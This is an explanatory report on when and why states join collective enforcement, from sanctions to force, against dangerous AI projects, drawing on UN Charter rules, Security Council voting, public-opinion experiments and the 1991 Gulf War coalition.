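# When states join collective enforcement against dangerous AI development

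## What collective enforcement is and who can authorise it

Collective enforcement, also called an enforcement action, is coercion by several states to stop or reverse conduct they consider unlawful or dangerous. It can take forms ranging from trade sanctions to the interception of ships to war. Groups of states have used it against Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran, sometimes with authorisation from the fifteen-member United Nations Security Council and sometimes without it. No group of states has yet used it against an AI project.

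Dangerous AI development here means training or research that the enforcing states judge could produce AI able to cause mass harm or escape human control. One state's project could harm people everywhere, yet the governments most worried about it might be unable to stop it by themselves. They would need the countries whose firms make advanced chips, the countries that host the data centres, inspectors with access and the expertise to understand what they find, and enough trading partners to make sanctions damaging. Some of these states are pivotal, meaning that enforcement would probably fail without them. The sole supplier of a chip-making machine would be one. Any of them may decline because it doubts the danger, earns money from the target, fears retaliation, or suspects that the leading powers want to cripple a competitor while continuing their own projects.

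### What a state can contribute

Joining can mean very different things. The contributions below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Contribution | What it could mean against an AI project | Main cost to the contributor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vote | Backing a resolution, or abstaining where a "no" would block it | Friction with the target and its friends |
| Intelligence | Sharing satellite images, shipping records or insiders' reports | Exposed sources and methods |
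| Sanctions | Freezing assets, barring payments and trade | Lost business, counter-sanctions |
| Export controls | Refusing to license chips, chip-making machines or rented computing power | Lost sales, customers who find other suppliers |
| Basing and transit | Opening airfields, ports and airspace | Becoming a target |
| Money | Paying for the operation, or for partners' losses | Public spending |
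| Forces | Sending ships, aircraft, troops or cyber units | Casualties and a long commitment |

The order can easily change for a particular country. A state whose largest company sells chip-making equipment might lose far more from an export ban than from lending a frigate.

Everyone would benefit from the end of a truly dangerous project, including governments that did nothing to end it. Governments are therefore tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the result of a collective action without contributing to it. Sanctions also tempt states to stay out because a state that keeps selling while others stop can charge more. A small country far from the supply chain can free ride without much effect on the outcome, but the action will probably fail if a pivotal state stays out. This gives the pivotal state bargaining power over the states that want to act.

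### The rules on sanctions and force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. This covers bombing a foreign data centre as well as invading a country. The ban applies whatever weapon is used. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, describes the Charter as technology-neutral and cites the International Court of Justice to the same effect.

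A government under pressure could also argue that training a model on its own soil is its own business. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter partly supports that argument, since it keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. But the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force.

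The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* treats a finding under Article 39 as a precondition for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Council must find that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. There is no fixed test for this finding, which Security Council Report calls political rather than strictly legal. Its examples show how broadly the Council has interpreted a threat to the peace. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although the threat was not military. In 2020 it said only that COVID-19 was "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement.

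So nothing in the text prevents the Council from finding that a training run threatens the peace. The difficulty is getting its members to agree, and to do so early enough. Security Council Report observes that the dangers of a new technology may become clear only after it is widely deployed, when they are harder to contain. To act early on AI, the Council would have to rule on a forecast, and it has little to build on. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* finds that the meaning of AI for Article 39 remains underdeveloped. States also disagree on whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

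Once it has made the finding, the Council can choose among several measures:

- Under Article 40 it can call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, which for AI might be a demand to suspend training while inspectors look into the facts.
- Under Article 41 it can order measures short of armed force, including a complete or partial break in economic relations and in "other means of communication". A ban on chip exports fits easily. Some lawyers also see textual support there for cutting digital connections.
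- Under Article 42 it can turn to force, including blockade, if it considers that the Article 41 measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". It need not try sanctions first.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 2(5) obliges them not to help the state being targeted. These duties are meant to limit free riding. The Charter is weaker on compensation. Under Article 50, a country that suffers special economic problems because of sanctions can consult the Council about them but has no right to payment.

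The UN Charter's drafters intended members to sign agreements under Article 43 placing troops, facilities and rights of passage at the Security Council's disposal. Article 44 would give a contributor outside the Council a part in decisions about its own contingent. Members never concluded the Article 43 agreements, so the Council has no army and instead authorises willing states to use force.

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows states to use force without a prior Security Council vote. It preserves individual and collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. States must immediately report what they do to the Council. Governments have long disagreed about whether the article also covers an attack that is about to happen. Even that broader reading would be hard to apply to an unfinished AI model, since there may be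 no attack in preparation and nobody who intends one. The case for self-defence would be stronger if a state had already used the system for a destructive attack.

States also need the Security Council's authorisation to take enforcement action through an alliance or regional organisation. Article 53 of the UN Charter requires this, except for action against the enemy states of the Second World War.

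Much of what a coalition could do to an AI project needs no authorisation. Under the UN Charter, governments may share intelligence and stop their own companies from selling chips abroad, although trade agreements may limit such export bans. Governments can also impose sanctions on their own, and a Security Council decision matters mainly because it obliges every UN member to do so. Using force is unlawful unless the coalition has a mandate (the text that grants authorisation and sets out who may do what, and for how long), an invitation from the state concerned or a sound claim of self-defence. A country that lends its airfields for an unlawful use of force also runs a legal risk.

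### Nine votes and the veto

Under Article 27, a Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any one of these five can therefore veto such a draft by voting against it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains this rule in reporting on a veto by China and Russia of a panel of sanctions experts.

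An abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* recounts that Russia abstained in October 2025 when the Council renewed its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, and the resolution passed. A permanent member can thus let an action go ahead without endorsing it, which is about the least it can do to help. A resolution also needs nine votes, so seven members can defeat a draft by withholding support, even if no one vetoes it.

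Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52(3). The rule does not apply to sanctions or force under Chapter VII. The United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, could therefore each veto such measures against a project on its own territory or an ally's. Unless the host government consents, Council enforcement is realistic only against projects outside the five permanent members and the states they protect.

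Permanent members also veto texts that they think others could interpret too broadly. In April 2026, China and Russia vetoed a draft on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Russia's deputy envoy told the General Assembly that it would have become a "carte blanche" for more military action, and China's envoy warned against granting "a license to the use of force", according to News' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026). An AI resolution that did not define "necessary measures" against a data centre would probably meet the same objection.

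If a UN Security Council mandate has an end date, any permanent member can end it by vetoing its renewal. Gaston reports that Russia vetoed a further renewal of the Western Sahara mission on 30 October 2026, ending a 35-year presence. A mandate without an end date continues until the Council decides to end it, and any permanent member can block that decision. States drafting a mandate for long-term inspections of AI projects would have to choose between these risks.

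### What the General Assembly can do

If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from doing its job, the General Assembly takes up the matter and can recommend collective measures, but not order them. Every member state has one vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. The basis for this role is *Uniting for peace* (1950), a resolution the Assembly passed by 52 votes to 5 after the Soviet Union had blocked Council action on Korea. When the Assembly is not in session, either a majority of UN members or nine members of the Council can call a meeting within 24 hours. The veto does not apply to the Council's vote to call one. In 1956 the Suez crisis went to the Assembly even though France and the United Kingdom voted against sending it there.

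*Uniting for peace* must comply with Article 12 of the Charter, which forbids the Assembly to make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions in that dispute. The resolution's premise is that a deadlocked Council is failing to exercise those functions.

The Assembly can only recommend action, so no state has to comply, and under Article 18 a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The 1950 resolution mentions armed force only "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression", not for a threat to the peace. Dangerous AI development would most likely count as a threat. If so, the Assembly could recommend a chip embargo, but the resolution would give little support to a coalition that wanted to bomb a data centre.

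Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013) counts eleven or twelve uses of the procedure up to 2013, most of which produced condemnations, inquiries or calls for troops to withdraw. The most substantial body the procedure created was the UN Emergency Force, sent to the Middle East during the Suez crisis. When some members disputed the cost of that force and of another in the Congo, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), that the spending counted as expenses of the organisation. It reasoned in part that the Suez force was not "enforcement action". *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koretsky* objects that the Court was playing down the force's military purpose.

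Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows the limits of turning to the General Assembly. *Power Shift* describes how eleven Security Council members sent the matter there in February 2022 despite Russia's veto. The war was still going on four years later, when the Assembly was resuming the same emergency session, according to UNN's *UN General Assembly resumes emergency session on Russian aggression against Ukraine* (2026).

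The Assembly has since made vetoes more awkward to cast by requiring a debate within ten working days of each one, unless an emergency session on the subject has already met (resolution 76/262, as described in Skai.gr's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)). Gaston wants it to go further and use its own powers to preserve monitoring and similar work that a veto has cut off. The observation commission that the Assembly created in 1950 could enter a country only by invitation or with consent. An Assembly body might inspect AI projects on the same terms, but a government determined to hide a project could refuse it entry.

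### Legality and legitimacy: Kosovo in 1999

An action is legal if the rules permit it and legitimate if governments and publics believe it is rightful. It can be one without the other.

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its violence against the Albanians of Kosovo, without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution that called the bombing a flagrant violation of the UN Charter and demanded that it stop. The resolution failed by 3 votes to 12, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999). Seven of the twelve states that voted against it were not NATO members. Slovenia's representative said he would have preferred the Council to authorise the bombing, but that it had primary, not exclusive, responsibility for peace.

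The vote did not make the bombing lawful, because refusing to condemn an action does not authorise it. Not every state believed the bombing was right, and India and Cuba denounced it in the same meeting. Two days before the vote, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement* (1999) that force "may be legitimate in the pursuit of peace", but insisted that the Council should be involved in any decision to use it.

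Before NATO bombed Yugoslavia, the UN Security Council had passed resolutions under Chapter VII that set out demands on the country, and the Dutch and French representatives defended the bombing as a response to its failure to meet them. A coalition that acted against an AI project without an earlier Council finding to cite would have a weaker case.

### Eight conditions for joining

Legal authority is one of several things that a government weighs when it decides whether to join an enforcement action, limit its part or refuse. Eight conditions matter most:

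- Agreement on the threat: the states whose help the action needs believe that the conduct is dangerous enough to justify coercion.
- Evidence: those states can examine proof of the conduct for themselves, without having to take a leading power's word for it.
- Authorisation: a body with the legal power to do so, above all the Security Council, has given formal permission.
- Limits on the task: the mandate, or the caveats that participants set on what their own forces or agencies may do, keeps the action from growing into something they did not accept.
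- Consultation: participants have a say in important decisions before the leading powers take them.
- Side payments: the leading powers offer aid, debt relief, trade access or some other benefit in return for support.
- Exposure to retaliation: the target or its allies can hurt a participant, whether by cutting trade, by cyberattack or by force.
- Whether the leading powers accept the same rule: the states that enforce a limit also submit to it, which for AI would mean opening their own largest training runs to the same inspectors.

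## Why states ask for authorisation before they join

A Security Council mandate makes force lawful, but governments have other reasons to want one. The most powerful states rarely need the UN's help to win a war, and going to the Council slows them down and limits their control, yet they usually go. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, notes that the United States won Council or NATO endorsement for virtually every military intervention it undertook after 1990. He adds that Germany, Japan and Canada will not intervene without a mandate from an international organisation.

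### What approval might do

One explanation is that states fear a dominant power. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability*, argues that governments go to the Council for reassurance about how the leading power will use its strength, rather than for a legal or moral verdict. On his account, the Council works as a pact among elites in which the major powers bargain over which uses of force they will tolerate, and other states treat the result as a shared limit. If the Council approves, cooperating with the leading power is fairly safe. If the leading power acts without approval, other governments know that many of them will think it has crossed that limit, and they can withhold cooperation together.

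In Thompson's account, the Council's approval gives foreign leaders information about the leading power's intentions. They usually know the facts of a crisis, he argues, but not what the leading power will do once it has won. The suspicion that leading powers want to cripple a competitor in AI is one such doubt. A promise of limited aims does little to settle it, because a state can easily make one whatever it intends. Submitting to the Council is harder, because the leading power gives up some freedom of action, bargains over a common position, waits, and lets unfriendly states scrutinise what it does. A state with larger ambitions would be less willing to accept these constraints, so accepting them is evidence of modest aims.

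Voters abroad have less information and little reason to study the matter. Thompson thinks they use the Council's decision as a shortcut. When governments that disagree about most things approve an action, it probably serves more than one country's interests. A coalition of friends cannot give the same assurance, since friends would have agreed anyway. He cites a January 2003 poll in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

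In Terrence Chapman's version of this argument, as summarised in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization* (Matsumura and Tago, 2019), the public learns almost nothing when a habitual opponent of the United States votes no, but infers that something is wrong with the plan when a close ally does. A yes from a habitual opponent should reassure the public for the same reason.

Ian Hurd emphasises that a government that regards the Council as the rightful authority feels some obligation to accept its decisions, including those it dislikes, much as a citizen may pay a tax she voted against. Thompson rejects this as the main motive of powerful states and argues that they go to the Council to make coercion less politically damaging. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a leader can seek a mandate for purely strategic reasons and still benefit from other people's belief in the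 Council's authority.

A sceptic would say that this takes the votes too seriously, because temporary members sell their votes and allies their participation, so the resolution mostly reflects how much support the leading power could afford to buy.

The explanations lead to different expectations, roughly as follows.

| Explanation | A habitual opponent vetoes | An ally vetoes | What else we should see |
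| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pact among elites (Voeten) | Support falls, because the major powers have no deal | Support falls | Governments that fear the leading power hold back when it bypasses the Council |
| Information (Thompson, Chapman) | Little change | Support falls sharply | Approval by a diverse body counts for more than approval by an alliance |
| Belief in the institution (Hurd) | Support falls, because the rightful body has not approved | Support falls about as much | People who trust the UN most react most |
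| Purchase (the sceptic) | Depends on what the leading power pays | Depends on what the leading power pays | Aid rises when a country gains a Council seat or joins a coalition |

### Whether approval moves the public

American presidents often become more popular when they enter a military confrontation. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, measured these gains in approval in militarised disputes between states from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for a range of other influences, they found that Security Council support increased the gain by as many as nine points.

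Nine points is the top of the range, and a regression on historical cases can rule out only the rival causes that someone has measured. Presidents also choose which disputes to take to the Council. Thompson considers the American record mixed, because presidents can also look tough and effective when they act alone. The finding also concerns the leading power's own voters, whereas a government deciding whether to join answers to a different public.

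Survey experiments avoid the problem of choice because researchers randomly assign the version of events each person reads. Tago and Ikeda's *An 'A' for Effort* (2013) reports one with about 2,000 people in Japan. In the main scenario, which Tago describes in *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (2015), a dictator in an invented oil-rich country orders mass killings, and the United States asks the Council to authorise "all necessary measures". Support for the American operation was about the same whether the Council approved the draft or Russia or China vetoed it, but fell when the United States withdrew it. In related work by Tago and Ikeda, adding countries to the coalition did little to raise Japanese support.

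Matsumura and Tago then asked what happens when an American ally casts the veto. They surveyed 2,149 people in September 2014 and another 1,257 in January 2018, using the same scenario. The figures are the percentages of respondents who approved of the American operation and of sending Japanese forces to join it.

| What the Council did | US operation, 2014 | Japanese forces, 2014 | US operation, 2018 | Japanese forces, 2018 |
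| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved with full support | 52 | 38 | 63 | 54 |
| Russia vetoed | 51 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| China vetoed | 48 | 30 | not asked | not asked |
| United Kingdom vetoed | 41 | 25 | not asked | not asked |
| France vetoed | 38 | 23 | 45 | 39 |
| US withdrew the draft | 36 | 23 | 35 | 28 |

The respondents were internet users who had signed up for surveys or paid online tasks, so the levels of support do not describe Japan as a whole. The gaps between the rows are more useful, and they fit Chapman better than Hurd. If people simply deferred to the institution, a Russian veto should have reduced support as much as a British one, but in 2014 it had almost no effect.

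Chapman's argument also implies that Chinese and Russian approval should impress people more when it is rare, but the evidence for this is weaker. In 2018, respondents who read that such approval was rare were no more supportive. The low figures for withdrawal have two possible explanations. Tago's is that the public gives credit for effort. But in the scenario, a vetoed draft had a majority of the Council behind it and a withdrawn one did not, so people may have been reacting to the missing majority. Under either explanation, a coalition that expected China to veto an AI resolution would have reason to force the vote, provided it had nine votes.

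Matsumura and Tago also asked what people believed about the operation. The Council's decision changed respondents' views on whether the operation was legal and legitimate, whether it served international society or American interests, and whether it would fail. It barely changed what they expected about cost, duration and casualties. Matsumura and Tago present this as evidence against Thompson, who they say expects approval to inform people about cost and intentions. That seems too strong, because Thompson mainly expects voters to learn whether an action serves collective or selfish ends, and those beliefs did change. The role of legality is less settled, because in an earlier survey that Tago describes, approval changed views of legitimacy but not of legality.

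Japan is a likely place to find such effects because it is an American ally with a pacifist constitution and, as Matsumura and Tago note, its public has long had high confidence in the UN. They also cite Joseph Grieco and colleagues, who concluded that in the United States UN authorisation is important for winning a majority of Republicans and essential for a majority of Democrats. So the effect is not limited to Japan, though it may be stronger there.

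The columns on Japanese forces are the most relevant to a government thinking of joining. Full approval instead of a withdrawn draft raised support for sending them by 15 points in 2014 and 26 points in 2018. Even with full approval, most respondents in 2014 were unwilling to send anyone, so a mandate can increase support for participation without winning over a majority.

A real crisis raises considerations that a survey about an invented country leaves out. Stanford Japan Barometer's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* (2026) describes a survey conducted in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that asked Japanese respondents about sending forces to the Strait of Hormuz. Respondents who read no argument averaged 2.00 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). A short text on Japan's dependence on Middle Eastern oil raised the average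 by 0.12 in the version for sending forces and by 0.28 in the version against. Texts about the American alliance or the legal basis made almost no difference, including one noting that many observers considered the American strikes unlawful.

The Stanford researchers did not test a Council vote, and their texts on the legal basis dealt with Japan's own rules on collective self-defence, so their result does not overturn the earlier experiments. It does suggest that people weigh their own livelihood more heavily than legal argument once a crisis is real. Governments would find it harder to appeal to people's livelihoods over an unfinished AI model, which has no equivalent of the oil price, at least until it causes harm. Some practitioners still think a mandate matters a lot. In Pacific Forum's *A view from Tokyo* (2026), a former Japanese diplomat credits the 1990 resolution on Iraq with helping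 Washington win understanding and support.

Nearly all of this research is about war. Thompson thinks his argument should also hold for economic coercion, but he tests it only on military intervention. We can do little more than guess whether voters in a chip-exporting country would care about a Security Council vote on export controls.

### Buying votes and recruiting partners

The sceptic's best-known evidence comes from the ten Council seats that rotate among countries for two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid countries received on and off the Council. When a country took a seat, its American aid rose by 59 percent and its UN aid by 8 percent, the latter apparently through the children's fund UNICEF. The increases were larger in years of major diplomatic events, when a vote was worth more, and their timing closely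 matched each country's election to the Council and its departure.

Need is hard to square with that timing, because a country does not become poorer when it joins the Council and recover two years later. The study is therefore good evidence that a seat brings in money. It is weaker evidence that the money changes votes, because Washington could be rewarding governments that would have voted its way regardless. It also provides no evidence about whether a government paid for its vote will later send a ship or enforce an embargo.

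A leading power may pay for votes with more than its own aid. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which uses Council voting records from 1960 to 2015, argues that the United States gives its own aid to governments that American voters like, but works through the International Monetary Fund, where the favour is less visible, for governments they distrust. If Thompson and Chapman are right, secrecy has a further advantage. A vote that everybody knows was bought is weak evidence of the action's merits, so a leading power that wants approval to persuade anyone has reason to hide what it paid.

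Recruiting participants takes a separate round of bargaining. Henke (2017), in *The Politics of Diplomacy*, studies how the United States builds military coalitions and stresses diplomatic embeddedness, her term for the sum of the bilateral and multilateral institutional ties between the United States and another country. In her later book, *Constructing Allied Cooperation*, she analyses 80 coalitions and argues that the states that most want an operation build the coalition for it. They draw up the plans, pick suitable partners and use their diplomatic contacts to negotiate those partners' participation. According to the book's closing chapter, *Power, Diplomacy, and Diplomatic Networks*, most coalitions under an international organisation also form this way. Relatively weak countries often get good terms, because they know how much the organisers want them to join.

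On this evidence, a mandate does not itself bring states into a coalition, though it may make them easier to recruit. Statistical comparisons can only partly isolate the effect of diplomatic ties, because countries with many ties to Washington also tend to share its interests and depend on its protection. The effect of payments is also hard to judge. Organisers have no need to pay eager partners, so the money goes to reluctant ones, and a simple comparison of paid and unpaid countries would make payment look less effective than it is. The point about hard bargains is probably the most useful one for AI enforcement. If a small country can extract concessions for a contingent the coalition could do without, a pivotal state could ask for much more.

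### The problem of selection

Leaders choose when to ask for a mandate, so the greater breadth of coalitions that have one may not be the mandate's effect. Suppose a leading power faces ten crises. Whatever the Council did, thirty countries would help in five of them and only ten would help in the other five. If the leading power goes to the Council only in the popular cases, authorised coalitions will be three times as large as unauthorised ones, even though no country joined because of a mandate.

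The historical record probably reflects some selection of this kind. Matsumura and Tago concede that a state expecting a veto may never go to the UN, so the count of failures omits many of the least popular proposals. The raw correlation between mandates and coalition size therefore overstates the effect of a mandate.

There is also a bias in the other direction, depending on why leaders seek mandates. Stefano Recchia, working from declassified documents and interviews with American officials, traces much of the pressure to seek them to the US military. Senior officers fear that an intervention will leave their troops with an open-ended job, so they want allies to share the burden and the UN or NATO to take over later. Civilians who favour intervention seek a mandate partly to win the officers' support. If Recchia is right, leaders sometimes ask for approval because the mission is long and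 unattractive. Few countries would volunteer for such a mission, so even a modest coalition might owe much to its mandate.

Recchia's method gets closer to motives than a regression can, but he studies only one country, and officials may remember their reasons as better than they were. His account also conflicts with that of Thompson, who holds that burden sharing is rarely a central concern for a powerful state using military coercion, and that its domestic politics do not explain why it goes to the Council. Both could be partly right, since an army that can win a war alone may still want help policing the aftermath.

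Experiments remove selection bias from the study of opinion, and the fixed terms of Council seats reduce it in the study of aid. Nobody can assign mandates to real governments at random, so we have to study the decision to join through close reading of cases. Thompson directly addresses the objection that a mandate only records existing support, using the war over Kuwait. Most of the governments that eventually supported the war had hesitated for months. By November 1990 Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except the United Kingdom had made Council approval a condition of supporting an offensive. This is strong evidence that the mandate did more than record existing support. It is not conclusive, because a government that demands a mandate may also be trying to delay, narrow the war's aims or get more in return for its support. The Council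 approved the use of force on 29 November, so no one found out which of these governments would have stayed away without a mandate.

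## The wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, with and without a mandate

The United States led wars against Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 1991 and 2003. In 1991, dozens of countries sent forces and the richer ones paid most of the extra cost. In 2003, several of the same allies refused to take part, and nearly all the invading troops were American or British. The Security Council had authorised force in the first war but not in the second. Comparing the two wars is an imperfect test of what a mandate does, because the evidence against Iraq and the aim of the war also changed.

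### Kuwait and Resolution 678

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and an American-led coalition defeated Iraq seven months later (Department of Defense, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, 1992). The Security Council demanded an Iraqi withdrawal on the day of the invasion and imposed a trade embargo four days later. Saudi Arabia, which feared it would be invaded next, invited American troops in.

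Countries joined in two stages. Weitsman (2010), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, finds that the partners readily agreed to deter an attack on Saudi Arabia but had more trouble agreeing to push Iraq out of Kuwait. Britain, Egypt and Syria all sent forces before the Council had authorised an offensive. The Saudi invitation and the right of collective self-defence gave them a legal basis for defending Saudi Arabia, but most of the coalition insisted on a resolution for driving Iraq out of Kuwait, as Thompson's account showed.

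The UN Security Council authorized force against Iraq on 29 November 1990, 119 days after the invasion of Kuwait. Twelve members voted for the resolution, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The Council's *Resolution 678 (1990)* gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply with its earlier resolutions, as "a pause of goodwill". After that date, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce those resolutions and to "restore international peace and security in the area". The coalition began bombing on 17 January, 49 days after the vote.

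The mandate was very loose. It had no end date, named no commander, and required the coalition only to keep the Council "regularly informed". In *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution* (1991), an interview published by the Middle East Research and Information Project, a man who had felt the American pressure directly found it inconceivable that members would freely back a force that was outside the Council's command and based on no specific article of the Charter. He recalled that James Baker, the US secretary of state, had visited the foreign ministers of all fourteen other Council members, and that American relations with Ethiopia, which voted yes, had suddenly improved. The United States had shunned high-level visits with China since the Tiananmen killings of 1989, but it invited China's foreign minister to Washington, where he met President Bush the day after the vote.

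Cuba and Yemen voted against force without disputing the facts. The day before, on 28 November, both had voted for a unanimous resolution condemning Iraq's attempts to change the make-up of Kuwait's population. Governments can agree about what a target has done and still disagree about how to respond.

### Who fought and who paid in 1991

Counts of coalition members vary with what qualifies as a contribution. Conahan (1991) told Congress in *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* that 36 countries had sent forces or support units to the Gulf region. GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), from the same congressional audit office, describes a coalition with units from the United States and 30 other countries. Weitsman counts 38 countries, including the United States, and nearly 800,000 troops. About 540,000 of those troops, or roughly two-thirds,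 were American. Britain sent about 40,000 people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Keeping an Eye on the Allies*.

The payments to the United States are better documented. The sums below come from Weitsman, are in billions of dollars, and include goods and services as well as cash.

| Contributor | Paid to the US | What else it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.9 | Hosted the coalition and sent forces |
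| Kuwait | 16.1 | Its government in exile and remaining forces joined the coalition |
| Japan | 10.0 | Sent minesweepers after the fighting |
| Germany | 6.5 | Sent a fighter squadron to Turkey and ships to the Mediterranean |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1 | Sent forces |
| South Korea | 0.3 | Provided ships and aircraft for transport |
| Others | 0.03 | Varied |

The total was $53.7 billion, about 88 percent of the $61 billion the operation was expected to add to American military spending. Conahan told Congress that allied cash should cover the new funding the Pentagon needed, so taxpayers would not have to. He put the whole cost at more than $100 billion, but about half of that was for a force the United States already maintained.

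The three Gulf monarchies paid more than two-thirds of the money, which is easy to explain because Iraq had invaded them or might threaten them next. Japan and Germany, much farther away, paid only under pressure. According to *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, Japan first pledged $1 billion and doubled it after criticism, while a German official argued that one nation should pay for a mainly American deployment.

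Japan and Germany both had constitutional reasons not to fight. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and the government read it as barring troops from combat abroad. A bill to send unarmed support personnel collapsed in parliament in November 1990. German governments read their Basic Law as confining the army to the defence of Germany and its NATO allies, until the Constitutional Court relaxed that reading in 1994. A German squadron could therefore go to Turkey, a NATO member, but not to Saudi Arabia.

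Even financial contributions came with conditions. Japan set aside $961 million of its contribution for transport, and Germany $272 million. American officials thought a later Japanese pledge of $9 billion was entirely for the United States, but Japan insisted it was for the multinational force and gave $700 million to other countries. Conahan knew of no formal written agreement behind the pledge. The Japanese parliament approved the money only in March 1991, after the fighting had ended. The contribution earned Japan little gratitude, and Kuwait left it out of an advertisement in American newspapers thanking the countries that had freed Kuwait.

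Participants also shaped how the coalition fought. American and Saudi commanders ran parallel chains of command, so troops from Arab and Islamic countries stayed under Arab control. French ground troops came under Saudi operational control, and British ground troops under American control. American, British, French and Egyptian officers helped plan the offensive, although Weitsman notes that the Americans did much of the work themselves. Syria insisted that its role was defensive. These arrangements gave governments with hostile publics some protection from criticism at home, but they made the command clumsier.

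### What Egypt gained and Yemen lost

Egypt sent about 35,000 troops. In return, the United States wrote off Egypt's military debt, which MEES's *Write Off of Egypt's US Military Debt Is Completed* (1991) puts at $6.7 billion including arrears. American officials openly called this a reward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Demands Equal Treatment if U.S. Forgives Egypt’s Arms Debt*. Israel promptly asked for the same treatment, which is a risk of publicly paying one partner.

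Gulf states also cancelled Egyptian debt. MERIP (1991) gives a reported range of $7 billion to $9 billion, while Alhurra's *Egypt’s Battle with Debt* puts it at about $6 billion. In May 1991 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed to write off $10 billion of the $20.2 billion Egypt owed its members, as MEES's *Paris Club Agrees to Write Off $10bn for Egypt Following IMF Accord* (1991) reports. This relief came in stages and also depended on an economic programme with the International Monetary Fund. The Christian Science Monitor's *Egyptian Economy Reaps Rewards of Gulf Stance* quotes a Western observer who said creditors' goodwill was "largely due" to Egypt's position in the crisis.

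The three sums come to well over $20 billion. But Egypt had sent its first troops in August 1990, before the debt relief was settled, and even before the invasion it had quarrelled with Iraq over Egyptians working there. The money probably helped President Mubarak sustain a policy he had his own reasons to choose.

Yemen, by contrast, lost American aid after its vote. The man interviewed by MERIP recalled a New York Times report in which an American official called it "the most expensive vote you'll ever take". The usual figure for the loss is $70 million, which appears in a later opinion piece (Common Dreams, 2010). The Los Angeles Times' *Returning Yemenis Burden Economy* estimates the cut at $21 million a year.

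Yemen's neighbours did far more damage. Saudi Arabia revoked the privileges that had let Yemenis live and work there freely, and between 600,000 and 900,000 people returned to a country of nearly 12 million, according to the same newspaper. MERIP's *Yemen Unification and the Gulf War* (1991) estimates that Yemen lost nearly $2 billion in aid, oil, tourism and trade in 1990 alone, though returning workers' savings offset some of the loss.

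According to MERIP, Saudi Arabia cut its aid to Yemen in August, three months before Resolution 678, because it was offended by Yemen's neutrality. Yemen had condemned the invasion but would not support sanctions. MERIP adds that the Saudis also disliked the recent unification of North and South Yemen and may have wanted the migrants gone anyway. The famous remark about the vote is therefore misleading, because Yemen was being punished for its whole policy, of which the vote was only the most visible part.

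Some countries that obeyed the embargo lost money too. In December 1990, a Security Council committee forwarded recommendations on eighteen states that had asked for help under Article 50, the Charter's provision for countries hurt by sanctions. They included India, Poland and Yemen itself. The substantial aid came from donors, who by May 1991 had pledged $16.1 billion to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and other affected countries and delivered $8.9 billion, according to Conahan.

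### Why the allies contributed

*Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, 1994) compares the contributions of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Egypt. It starts from the theory of free riding, which predicts that the largest state will bear a disproportionate share of the burden while smaller ones do little. The United States did bear the largest share, but the other five contributed substantially even though they could have left the job to the United States.

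They found that a sense of threat explained part of this. Dependence on the United States explained more, because dependent allies made sizeable contributions even when other considerations weighed against doing so. Japan, the clearest case, paid $10 billion although it was far from Iraq and could expect the Americans to act whether or not it contributed. They caution that Japan depended so heavily on American protection that their theory was the one most likely to fit, so the case is weaker evidence for it.

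Domestic politics then determined what kind of help states gave. Leaders who needed their ally but faced a public that opposed fighting sent money instead of troops. This suggests that asking for one specific contribution can lose a partner that would have offered another.

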